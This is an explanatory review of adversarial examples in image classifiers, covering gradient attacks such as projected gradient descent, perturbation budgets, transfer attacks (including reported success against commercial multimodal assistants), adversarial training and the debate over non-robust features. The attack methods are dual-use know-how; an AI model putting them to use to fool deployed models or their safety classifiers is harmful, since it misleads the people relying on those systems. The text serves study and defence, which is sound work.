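# Adversarial examples as evidence that learned concepts differ from human concepts

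## Adversarial examples and what they might show about concepts

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered or built to make a machine-learning model err. In the textbook case, an attacker changes the brightness of each pixel in a photograph by an amount that a person would not notice, and a model that had named the object correctly now names something else, often with high confidence. Researchers have known of the effect in image-recognition networks since 2013, and it persists. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2 with altered images, using only basic techniques that were about ten years old.

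Much of the interest in adversarial examples comes from computer security, but they are also evidence about what models learn. A model trained on labelled photographs learns some way of sorting images into cats and everything else. If a change that leaves the cat in plain view makes the model stop classifying the image as a cat, the model's category may never have quite matched the human one. This matters beyond photographs because developers also train models to stand in for human judgements of quality, and then optimise other systems to get high scores from those models.

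### Classifiers and their boundaries

An image classifier is a function. It takes a list of numbers, the brightness values of the pixels, and returns one score for each category on a fixed list. The category with the highest score is its answer. A great deal of research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories such as cat, frog and truck. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, so it amounts to 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. (Two other collections come up often: MNIST, which holds small grey images of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, which holds larger photographs in 1,000 categories.)

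Every possible image of CIFAR-10 size is therefore a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions. Nearly all of those points look like coloured static, but the classifier still labels each one. The surface that separates the points it labels "cat" from the rest is its concept boundary for cats. People have a boundary too, since they would accept some of these images as cats and reject others, but theirs is vague and nobody can write it down. Training forces the two boundaries to agree only at the photographs in the training set. The usual test, accuracy on fresh photographs from the same source, checks a few thousand more points of much the same kind and gives no direct information about the rest of the cube.

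### The discovery

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than modern image recognition. Goodfellow (2017) begins his timeline in 2004 with a method for getting messages past spam filters, and Battista Biggio's group published an attack on neural networks in 2013. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) brought the problem to the attention of deep-learning researchers at the end of that year. Szegedy and colleagues took a correctly classified image, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output that label. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser. The method worked for every image they tried on every network they studied. With AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, they produced a set of photographs that looked unchanged to a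 person but that the network all labelled "ostrich".

Their most informative result is the comparison with random noise. They added so much noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. A calculated change about one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. The network was therefore fragile in particular directions rather than in general, and an optimiser finds those directions easily while random sampling almost never does.

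A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published the example that most introductions reproduce. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, they changed each pixel value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The classifier GoogLeNet then labelled the panda a gibbon with high confidence. They attributed the error to the nearly linear response of such networks, which lets thousands of tiny changes add up.

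### Following the gradient

The panda attack needed only one calculation. When developers train a network, they compute a loss, a number that is large when the scores are wrong, and then its gradient with respect to the network's internal weights. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. This shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to make the answer worse. Goodfellow and his co-authors used only the sign of each entry and moved every pixel value by the same small amount in that direction.

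One step is crude, because the gradient changes as the image moves. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, takes many short steps instead. After each step it checks whether the image has strayed further from the original than the rules allow, and if so it moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. That correction is the "projection". Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

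$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, $y$ is the correct label, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the length of a step. $S$ is the set of permitted changes and $\Pi$ is the projection. (The attack climbs the loss. The word "descent" survives because climbing a function is the same as descending its negative.) An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer raises the score of that category instead.

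A gradient-based search for adversarial examples is not guaranteed to find the permitted image with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses, which led them to conjecture that an attacker using only gradients will rarely do much better.

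### How large a change

The limit in that procedure is the perturbation budget, written epsilon. Researchers measure it in two main ways. L-infinity caps the change to each number in the image separately, while L2 caps the total length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the standard public ranking of robust image classifiers, adopted both, and uses 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet.

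A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value move by at most 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all 3,072 values move by the full amount, the length of the change is 0.031 times the square root of 3,072, or about 1.74. For comparison, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the expected squared distance between two random points in the pixel cube as 3,072 divided by 6, or 512, which corresponds to a distance of about 22.6. The whole budget is less than 8% of that. Random points look like static, not photographs, so the comparison only indicates the size of the space, but it gives a sense of how small a change can turn "cat" into "truck". The L2 budget of 0.5 allows an even smaller total change, though the attacker may distribute it unevenly. It could move a single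 colour value across half its range, or all 3,072 by a little over two steps each.

Researchers use these budgets for convenience, not as a theory of human sight. Counting a model's errors on altered images requires correct labels, and asking people to label every attack is slow and expensive. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a shortcut in which the researcher copies the original photograph's label and picks a budget, ideally the largest possible, at which that label should still be correct. Goodfellow regards this as a game for basic research, remote from what real attackers do. The shortcut fails when the budget is too large, because an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any photograph into a plain grey square, to which the copied label no longer applies.

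### Transfer

An attack built on one network might exploit only that network's quirks. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two non-overlapping halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Altered digits that fooled the first network every time gave the second an error rate of 5.9%, compared with about 2% on ordinary digits. This effect was weak, but when they made the same alterations about 50% larger, the second network's error rate rose to 43%. Random noise of the same size produced an error rate of 2.7%.

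An adversarial example made for one model can also fool another, which is called transfer. Different models often make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues gave altered digits to a deep network and a much simpler classifier. When both were wrong, the simple classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, out of nine possible wrong digits.

Attackers also use transfer against commercial models whose workings they cannot inspect, by building the altered image on public models and then submitting it to the commercial ones. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report success rates of up to 93% against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying those models while constructing the attack.

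### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training, label them correctly and train the model on them. Mądry and colleagues describe this as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the permitted change to an input that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the loss on the changed input. The attack used in training has to be strong. When they trained with the one-step method at larger budgets, their networks learned to withstand that method but had no resistance to projected gradient descent.

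Researchers measure a defence's success by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can check every change, so they run the strongest attacks they know and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, which a better attack can only lower. Many proposed defences looked good because the attacks used to test them were too weak. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains that one common failure is to hide the gradient, which shows the attacker how to change an image, while the model still misclassifies the same images. The attacker can then train a substitute model, follow its gradient, and transfer the resulting adversarial examples to the defended model. Croce and colleagues therefore score all entries with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence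 of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients at all.

Ordinary, or clean, accuracy can be far higher than robust accuracy. One conventionally trained network that Salvatore and colleagues examined classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255. Adversarial training narrows the gap but lowers clean accuracy. The network that Mądry's group trained in 2017 scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under their hardest attack, while the same design with ordinary training scored 95.2% on clean images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares how much clean accuracy models lose when they are made robust. The published robust models it includes have clean accuracies from 82% to 94% and robust accuracies from 27% to 64% at 8/255.

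### From a mistake to a concept

Soon after the first of these results, Goodfellow and colleagues concluded in 2014 that such classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts". They compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural images but exposed as a fake on other inputs. Mądry's group wrote more cautiously that models were not learning the concepts "in a robust manner", so a model could still have roughly the right concept but apply it badly.

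The definition of an adversarial example does not mention people, so it does not settle whether learned concepts differ from human ones. Goodfellow, who coined the term, defines these inputs as ones "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", and he judges mistakes against correct behaviour rather than human opinion. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of picking out prime numbers, where arithmetic determines the right answer and a hurried person may well get it wrong. The definition also does not require a small change to an existing input, or any change at all. Goodfellow counts a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". In object recognition, human labels are the best available standard of correctness, so mistakes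 and disagreements with people mostly coincide. They are still different, and a mistake on its own is little evidence about concepts, since a person can misread a smudged 7 as a 1 and still have the usual concept of seven.

It takes an argument to get from mistakes on adversarial examples to the conclusion that learned concepts differ from human ones, and people who make this argument tend to conflate four claims that need different evidence.

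One possible conclusion from adversarial examples is that models and people classify some images differently. Researchers who give an altered image the original's label assume this difference without testing it. To establish it, they have to show people the altered images, then check whether the disagreements are isolated points or fill large regions of the space of possible images.

Another possibility is that models and people rely on different cues. Goodfellow compares such models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. A model might rely on patterns no person uses, or it might use the shape of the ears, as people do, but give it the wrong weight. Both would produce the same mistake on the same altered cat image, so telling them apart requires changing the cues, for instance by controlling which patterns the training data contain.

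A third claim is that the differences are systematic and shared between models. The transfer of adversarial examples between models is the natural evidence for this, but it has more than one explanation. Models trained on similar data by similar methods might share a defect of the method. Or they might all have found a real pattern in the data that people overlook, in which case it would be awkward to call their use of it a mistake.

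The final claim is that the differences matter once something optimises against the model. A network that classifies nearly 95% of ordinary photographs correctly can be useful for years without anyone accidentally finding the inputs on which it behaves oddly. A search that follows the gradient finds them in a few steps. Such a search need not be malicious, since training one system to raise the score that another assigns is also a search of this kind. The claim can hold even if models use the same cues as people, because an optimiser can exploit an error whatever its origin. If the cues do differ, the claim can still fail when the optimiser stays close to inputs on which the model and people agree.

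## Classifiers that learn from patterns people cannot see

Researchers can test whether classifiers rely on different cues from people by controlling which patterns a training set contains and checking what a network learns from it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They concluded that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that predict the correct label, and that a small perturbation can reverse these patterns. Training rewards a network only for accuracy, so the network learns to use the patterns, and an attack works by changing them.

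### Useful and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that takes an image and returns a number. A feature might measure how furry the object looks, or it might be a weighted sum of pixel values that corresponds to nothing a person could name. They rescale every feature to have a mean of zero and a variance of one over the data. For simplicity, they consider only two categories, with the label $y$ equal to +1 or −1.

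A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. Formally, $f$ is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho$ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

where the average runs over images $x$ and labels $y$ from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst permitted change to each image:

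$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted perturbations, and "inf" takes the worst case for the feature over that set. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \geq 0$. It predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong label on average.

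The case of a simple weighted sum of pixels makes it easier to see which features are fragile. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, takes $f(x) = a^{T}x / \|a\|_\Sigma$, where $a$ is the list of weights and $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum across the data. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts this feature by $a^{T}\delta/\|a\|_\Sigma$. With an L2 budget of $\epsilon$, the most harmful shift an attacker can produce is $\epsilon\|a\|/\|a\|_\Sigma$, where $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$, so the usefulness that remains under attack is

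$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The penalty is large when the weighted sum varies little between photographs, because a small change then moves the sum far outside its normal range.

These definitions don't mention human sight, but the perturbation budget connects them to it. If the budget is too small to change people's judgements, people cannot be relying on any feature that a change within that budget reverses. Ordinary training does not discourage such features, because the loss falls whenever the network puts weight on something that predicts the label. Adversarial training discourages them by computing the loss after the worst permitted change.

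### Filtering the training images

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, a network should withstand attacks even after ordinary training, as long as the training data lacks those features. Ilyas and colleagues could not edit features directly, so they used a robust network as a filter. They trained this network adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, then treated the activity in its last internal layer, which feeds a linear classifier, as the features it uses.

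For each training photograph $x$, they picked another training photograph at random and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent for 1,000 steps, until it produced nearly the same activity as $x$:

$$\min_{x_r}\;\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

Here $g$ gives the last-layer activity and $x_r$ is the new image, which has the same label as $x$. They picked the starting photograph without regard to the label, so anything left of it in the new image should not help a new network predict the category. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

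They then trained new networks on these images in the ordinary way. The table gives each network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test photographs, both unmodified and under attack with two L2 budgets.

| Training method and images | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered through a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
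| Ordinary training, images filtered through an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on the "robustified" images was substantially resistant to attack, though much less so than the adversarially trained one. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, not only on the network's design or training procedure.

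### Training on labels that look wrong

Their more surprising experiment did the reverse, leaving only the non-robust features to learn from. They first trained an ordinary classifier. Then, for each training photograph, they chose a target category and used projected gradient descent to find a small perturbation that made the classifier output that category. The L2 budget was again 0.5, so the image looked unchanged. They labelled the altered image with the target category. To a person, the resulting set would look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.

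They built two such sets, choosing each target at random for the first and using the next category on the list for the second, so that all the cats were labeled "deer" and all the deer "dog". They trained a new network on each set and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. They repeated the experiment on restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that sorts animals into nine broad groups, with a larger L2 budget of 3 to suit the larger images.

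| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. Both networks did far better without having seen a single image whose label a person would accept.

The fixed-target set shows most clearly how this is possible. Every training image labeled "deer" is a photograph of a cat plus a faint perturbation that raises the first classifier's score for deer. A new network can therefore associate "deer" with the visible cat, the faint pattern, or both. When the network is tested on an ordinary photograph of a deer, the visible animal should lead it to predict "dog", because every visible deer in training had that label. Only the faint pattern could lead it to predict "deer". If that pattern were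 peculiar to the first classifier, ordinary photographs of deer would not contain it and the network would get almost everything wrong. Since the network classifies 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, real photographs of deer must contain some version of the pattern.

Ilyas and colleagues also found that this network gave the label its training set had paired with the visible animal on only 16.2% of test photographs. They built a second fixed-target set for comparison by attacking a robust network, which a perturbation of the same size cannot easily mislead. A network trained on that set gave the label paired with the visible object 65.5% of the time and the correct label only 5.8% of the time. The original result is therefore unlikely to be a general side effect of perturbing and relabelling images.

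This experimental design provides good evidence that models use different cues than people do, because the researchers know what the training set contains and which class the visible content of each image suggests. It does not show how people would judge the same patterns, because Ilyas and colleagues tested no human subjects. They inferred from the size of the perturbations and the appearance of the images that people cannot see the patterns.

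### Why attacks transfer

Non-robust features could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the faint patterns are in the photographs themselves, two networks trained separately on similar photographs will probably both learn them, and a perturbation that reverses a pattern for one will reverse it for the other. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a fixed-target set they had built by attacking a ResNet-50. The designs that classified ordinary photographs most accurately after this training were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often.

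When an attack on one network's input transfers to another network, it shows that the two respond to inputs in similar ways, but they may still work differently inside. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares attacks on a network's input with attacks that add noise to its internal activity. Two networks can compute exactly the same function with different internal representations. Every attack on the input then transfers between them, but an attack on the internal activity almost never does. Experiments on image classifiers followed the same pattern.

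### Two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues support their experiments with a case simple enough to solve exactly. Each input $x$ is a list of numbers drawn from one of two bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds. The clouds are centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and have the same shape, described by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The learner estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from examples, then uses the sign of $x^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ to assign each new input to a cloud.

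The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives a high weight to directions in which the data vary little. Suppose an input consists of two measurements. The first averages +3 in one category and −3 in the other, with a standard deviation of 3. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first alone would classify about 84% of inputs correctly and the second alone about 98%, so a good classifier relies mainly on the second. It gives the first measurement a weight of 3/9 ≈ 0.33 and the second a weight of 0.1/0.0025 = 40. A typical positive input scores 1 + 4 = 5. An attacker who lowers the second measurement by 0.2 reduces the score to 1 − 4 = −3 and changes the answer, whereas the same change to the first measurement would reduce the score by less than 0.1.

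The classifier in this example has made no mistake about the data. It measures distance relative to the data's own spread, so a change of 0.2 in the second measurement is large, at four standard deviations. The attacker's L2 budget treats a change of 0.2 as equally small in every direction. The vulnerability comes from the mismatch between these two measures. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version for an attacker who pays a penalty $C$ for the size of each perturbation. Even when the learner has estimated the clouds perfectly, the attack raises its loss by

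$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(1+\frac{1}{C\sigma_i-1}\right)^{2}-d$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the variance of the data in direction $i$ and $d$ is the number of directions. (The penalty must be high enough that $C\sigma_i$ is above 1 in every direction.) The terms for directions with little variance are the largest. For a given total variance, the damage is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions, which is when the two measures of distance agree.

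They also solve for what adversarial training learns in this setting. It finds the same centres but, for small budgets, replaces the true covariance with

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^{2}}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a number that falls as the budget grows. The effect is to treat every measurement as noisier than it is, and to exaggerate most for the measurements that vary least. A robust classifier therefore gives up some real information to bring its measure of distance closer to the attacker's. People chose that measure to approximate what they notice, which is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon".

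### The replies in *Distill*

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several replies to these experiments, most of which included new experiments. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered each reply in *Discussion and Author Responses*.

Gabriel Goh, then at OpenAI, suspected that visible features had leaked into the random-target set. A perturbation towards "frog" might make an image very slightly more frog-like in ways that a person could in principle see. When the targets are random, the visible content starts out unrelated to the labels, so even a slight nudge of this kind gives a network a genuine clue. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, took ten features from a simple linear model whose robustness he could verify mathematically. He trained a classifier on the random-target set using only those features, and it scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.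 He attributes at least that much of the original accuracy to leakage, and more complicated robust features might account for more. (He puts the original accuracy at 88%, but that is the restricted ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%.)

The same test on the fixed-target set gave 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, as expected when visible features point to the wrong label. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had built the fixed-target set because they were worried about leakage. The fixed-target accuracy of 43.7% is therefore much better evidence than the higher figure of 63.3%.

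In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, used it to relabel the training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these errors scored 49.7% on ordinary test photographs. Wallace also trained a network on pictures of clothing that a digit classifier had labelled as numbers, and it read handwritten digits with 91% accuracy. He regards these results as distillation, in which a trained model passes on what it has learned through the labels it assigns, and he considers the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues a special case.

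The original team largely accepted this description. They pointed out that their effect carries over to networks of different designs, so what passes from one network to another must be features rather than particular weights. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass "frog" because of the green background, and a new network could learn from that error that green suggests frogs, which is often true. But people can see a green background, so Wallace's result means that learning from wrong labels does not by itself show that a network is using patterns people cannot see. The case for invisible patterns depends on the small perturbation budget and on the visible content being misleading, as it is in the fixed-target set.

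Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that use no features shared between networks. To attack one network, he trained ten others from different random starting points. Each step of the attack changed the image to push the target network towards the wrong label and the other ten towards the correct one. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, these attacks fooled the target 98.6% of the time. They made a newly trained network output the same wrong label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks.

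Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with his non-transferring examples. The new network scored 2.5% on ordinary photographs and followed the visible object 75.9% of the time, so it had learned nothing about real images from the perturbations. He concluded that whether adversarial examples are features or bugs depends on how one looks for them. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, so fixing the bugs will not remove the vulnerability. They added that his examples support their account of transfer, since a network learns nothing about real images from the perturbations that fail to transfer.

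Nakkiran's own run with ordinary attacks also qualifies one of the original findings. With the L-infinity budget, his network gave the correct label to 23.7% of ordinary photographs, and on 40.4% it gave the label that had been paired with the visible object in training. A network can evidently learn the faint patterns even when the visible content contradicts them, but whether it relies on them more than on the visible content depends on the attack used to make the training set.

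Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile patterns. The images are all black or all white with a little noise in the pixels, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. He trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 was then enough to reverse almost any of its answers. The same network was still robust after a single pass through the data, so in this case the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

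His remaining objection is to the definition of a non-robust feature, which he calls "vacuous". For any robust feature, one can define a second function that has the same value on every real photograph but the opposite value at nearby points where no photograph lies. This function meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, so every dataset has such features and we learn nothing about the data from their existence. Goh describes a related problem in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. A mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one can also meet the definition, although all its predictive power comes from the robust part.

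Ilyas and his co-authors conceded to Goh that their definition allows such mixtures, but argued that their experiment rules them out as the explanation. An attack on a mixture would reverse only its useless part. In the fixed-target set, the useful part would then be paired with the wrong label, and a network that learned it would fail on ordinary photographs, which their networks did not. The same argument applies to Nakkiran's artificial functions, because a new network would learn nothing about photographs from seeing them reversed at points where no photograph lies. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition expresses. Both Goh and the original team regard a better definition as an open problem.

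### How much of an attack uses real patterns

This exchange showed that adversarial examples can come from patterns in the data or from blind spots in one network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often each occurs. For every network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting points. They averaged the four networks' outputs for the original image and for the altered one, then divided the distance between the two averages by the typical distance for two real photographs with the corresponding labels. A score of 1 means that the four networks respond to the altered image as they would to a real photograph of something else. A score near 0 means that they hardly respond to the alteration, so the attack relies on a blind spot in the network it targeted.

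Blind spots were common when the budget was very small. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 at an L-infinity budget of 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at the usual budget of 8/255. Reaching a blind spot often takes a smaller change than reversing a real pattern, but once the budget is large enough to reverse real patterns, the gradient leads the attack to do that instead.

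Crawford and colleagues also tested whether the two types of attack survive the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts that developers apply to training images. After such changes, ordinary attacks kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Attacks made by Nakkiran's non-transferring method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and in 85.7% of cases the network returned to the correct answer. Training with these random changes favours patterns that survive them, so an attack that depends on such patterns should survive too. The blind spots used by Nakkiran's method occupy small regions around particular images, and a slight shift or rotation is enough to move an image out of them.

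The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It reduced the share of blind-spot attacks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the perturbation needed to alter the shared patterns averaged 0.38 in L2 with or without it. Adversarial training raised that average to 1.61.

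A result from Crawford and colleagues weakens the evidence from the earlier experiment with filtered images. They rebuilt the robustified CIFAR-10 set and trained a network on it. The network's accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Nearly all the successful attacks used shared patterns rather than blind spots, so the robustified images must still contain non-robust features, which ordinary training learns again. The experiment with mislabelled sets replicated better, with accuracies of 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones.

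### Artefacts or properties that people miss

Crawford and colleagues count a pattern as a feature of the data if several networks of the same design respond to it. But networks could also share a pattern because their design and training produce it. In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested that this could be true of some of the patterns Ilyas and colleagues had found, which most commentators had treated either as noise or as genuine regularities in the data. He calls such patterns artefacts, meaning systematic, repeatable patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. For example, the horn of a passing train seems to drop in pitch although the horn itself does not change. Anyone who understands the Doppler effect can use the drop to work out the train's speed, but a listener who does not will draw a false conclusion about the horn.

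He gives a closer parallel from signal processing. When engineers add up smooth waves to approximate a signal with a sudden jump, the sum overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot reliably indicates where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. Similarly, a non-robust feature could predict "deer" on ordinary photographs without measuring any property of deer.

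The other possibility is that networks detect real properties that people miss. Many animals have four kinds of colour receptor, one more than most people, and see contrasts in birds' plumage that we cannot. Buckner does not think we should dismiss a pattern just because it is unfamiliar to people. He draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that evolution gave people their sense of which similarities matter and that sciences gradually abandon it as they mature. To tell artefacts from real properties, Buckner proposes analysing the same data with many different learning methods. A pattern that turns up regardless of the method is less likely to be an artefact.

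In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by filtering images through a robust or an ordinary classifier, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They then trained networks on each version by four methods. Three of these use no labels, and instead train the network on tasks such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They measured how well a simple classifier could sort images using each network's internal activity, and compared the result with that of a network trained by the same method on the original photographs. Under the least favourable method, networks trained on the robust images kept 79% of the original accuracy, while those trained on the non-robust images kept only 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

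This evidence for artefacts is inconclusive. Li and colleagues extracted the patterns from a classifier trained on labels, so the patterns would be expected to suit that kind of training best. A method that learns by filling in missing parts of an image may also gain little from a faint pattern, even one that predicts the label well. And the result of the fixed-target experiment still requires ordinary photographs to contain some trace of the patterns.

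Such patterns can be useful in medical images, but they apply narrowly. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five collections. Networks trained on apparently mislabelled images scored 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Some of this accuracy may come from leakage of the kind Goh found, since the targets were random. Adversarial training, which discourages non-robust features, lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by 2 to 12 percentage points. But when Mouton and colleagues blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded the images, the adversarially trained networks did better than ordinary ones on four of the five collections. On degraded tissue slides they scored 45.8%, against 24.9% for ordinary networks.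 A pattern that stops working when someone compresses the file is unlikely to be a property of the tissue, even if it is a real regularity in that collection of images.

The same reliance on fine detail can also cause errors on unaltered photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and robust networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Depending on the pair of networks, only the robust one was right on 4.3% to 5.0% of the photographs, and only the ordinary one on 8.3% to 12.3%. Any two networks will disagree on some images, so these figures alone do not show that fine detail is to blame. But when the researchers filtered the finest detail out of photographs that only the robust network had classified correctly, the ordinary network got 31.8% of them right. Pasting that detail onto other photographs transferred the wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. In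 these photographs, at least, the effect of the misleading detail depends on the rest of the image.

Some non-robust features may also be less strange than they look. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon present evidence that at least some of them respond to the same patterns as robust features, and appear meaningless only when researchers inspect them through gradients and perturbations. A network might then be detecting something close to a cat's ear, but with a detector that is easy to disrupt. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival or perhaps complementary account. It also traces the problem to the inside of the network, where features interfere with one another because the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

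## Mathematical accounts of why small changes suffice

Several mathematical results predict adversarial examples from basic facts, such as the number of pixels in an image or that a classifier occasionally errs. The experiments with mislabelled photographs suggest that networks use patterns people cannot see, but these results do not depend on such patterns. If one of them were the whole explanation, a classifier could have much the same concept of a cat as a person does and still fail on a slightly altered photograph.

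### Many small changes add up

The simplest account comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who start with a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, so its score for an image $x$ is $w^{T}x$, and a perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $w^{T}\eta$. An attacker who may move each value by at most $\epsilon$ does best by raising the values that have positive weights and lowering the rest. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total is

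$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

where $n$ is the number of values in the image and $m$ is the average size of a weight.

An ImageNet photograph at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights average 0.01 in size and the attacker moves every value by 1/255 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 5.9, enough to raise the probability of "gibbon" from 1% to 79%. If the attacker instead moves each value up or down at random by the same amount, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.015. With $n$ values, the aligned change grows in proportion to $n$, while the typical random change grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

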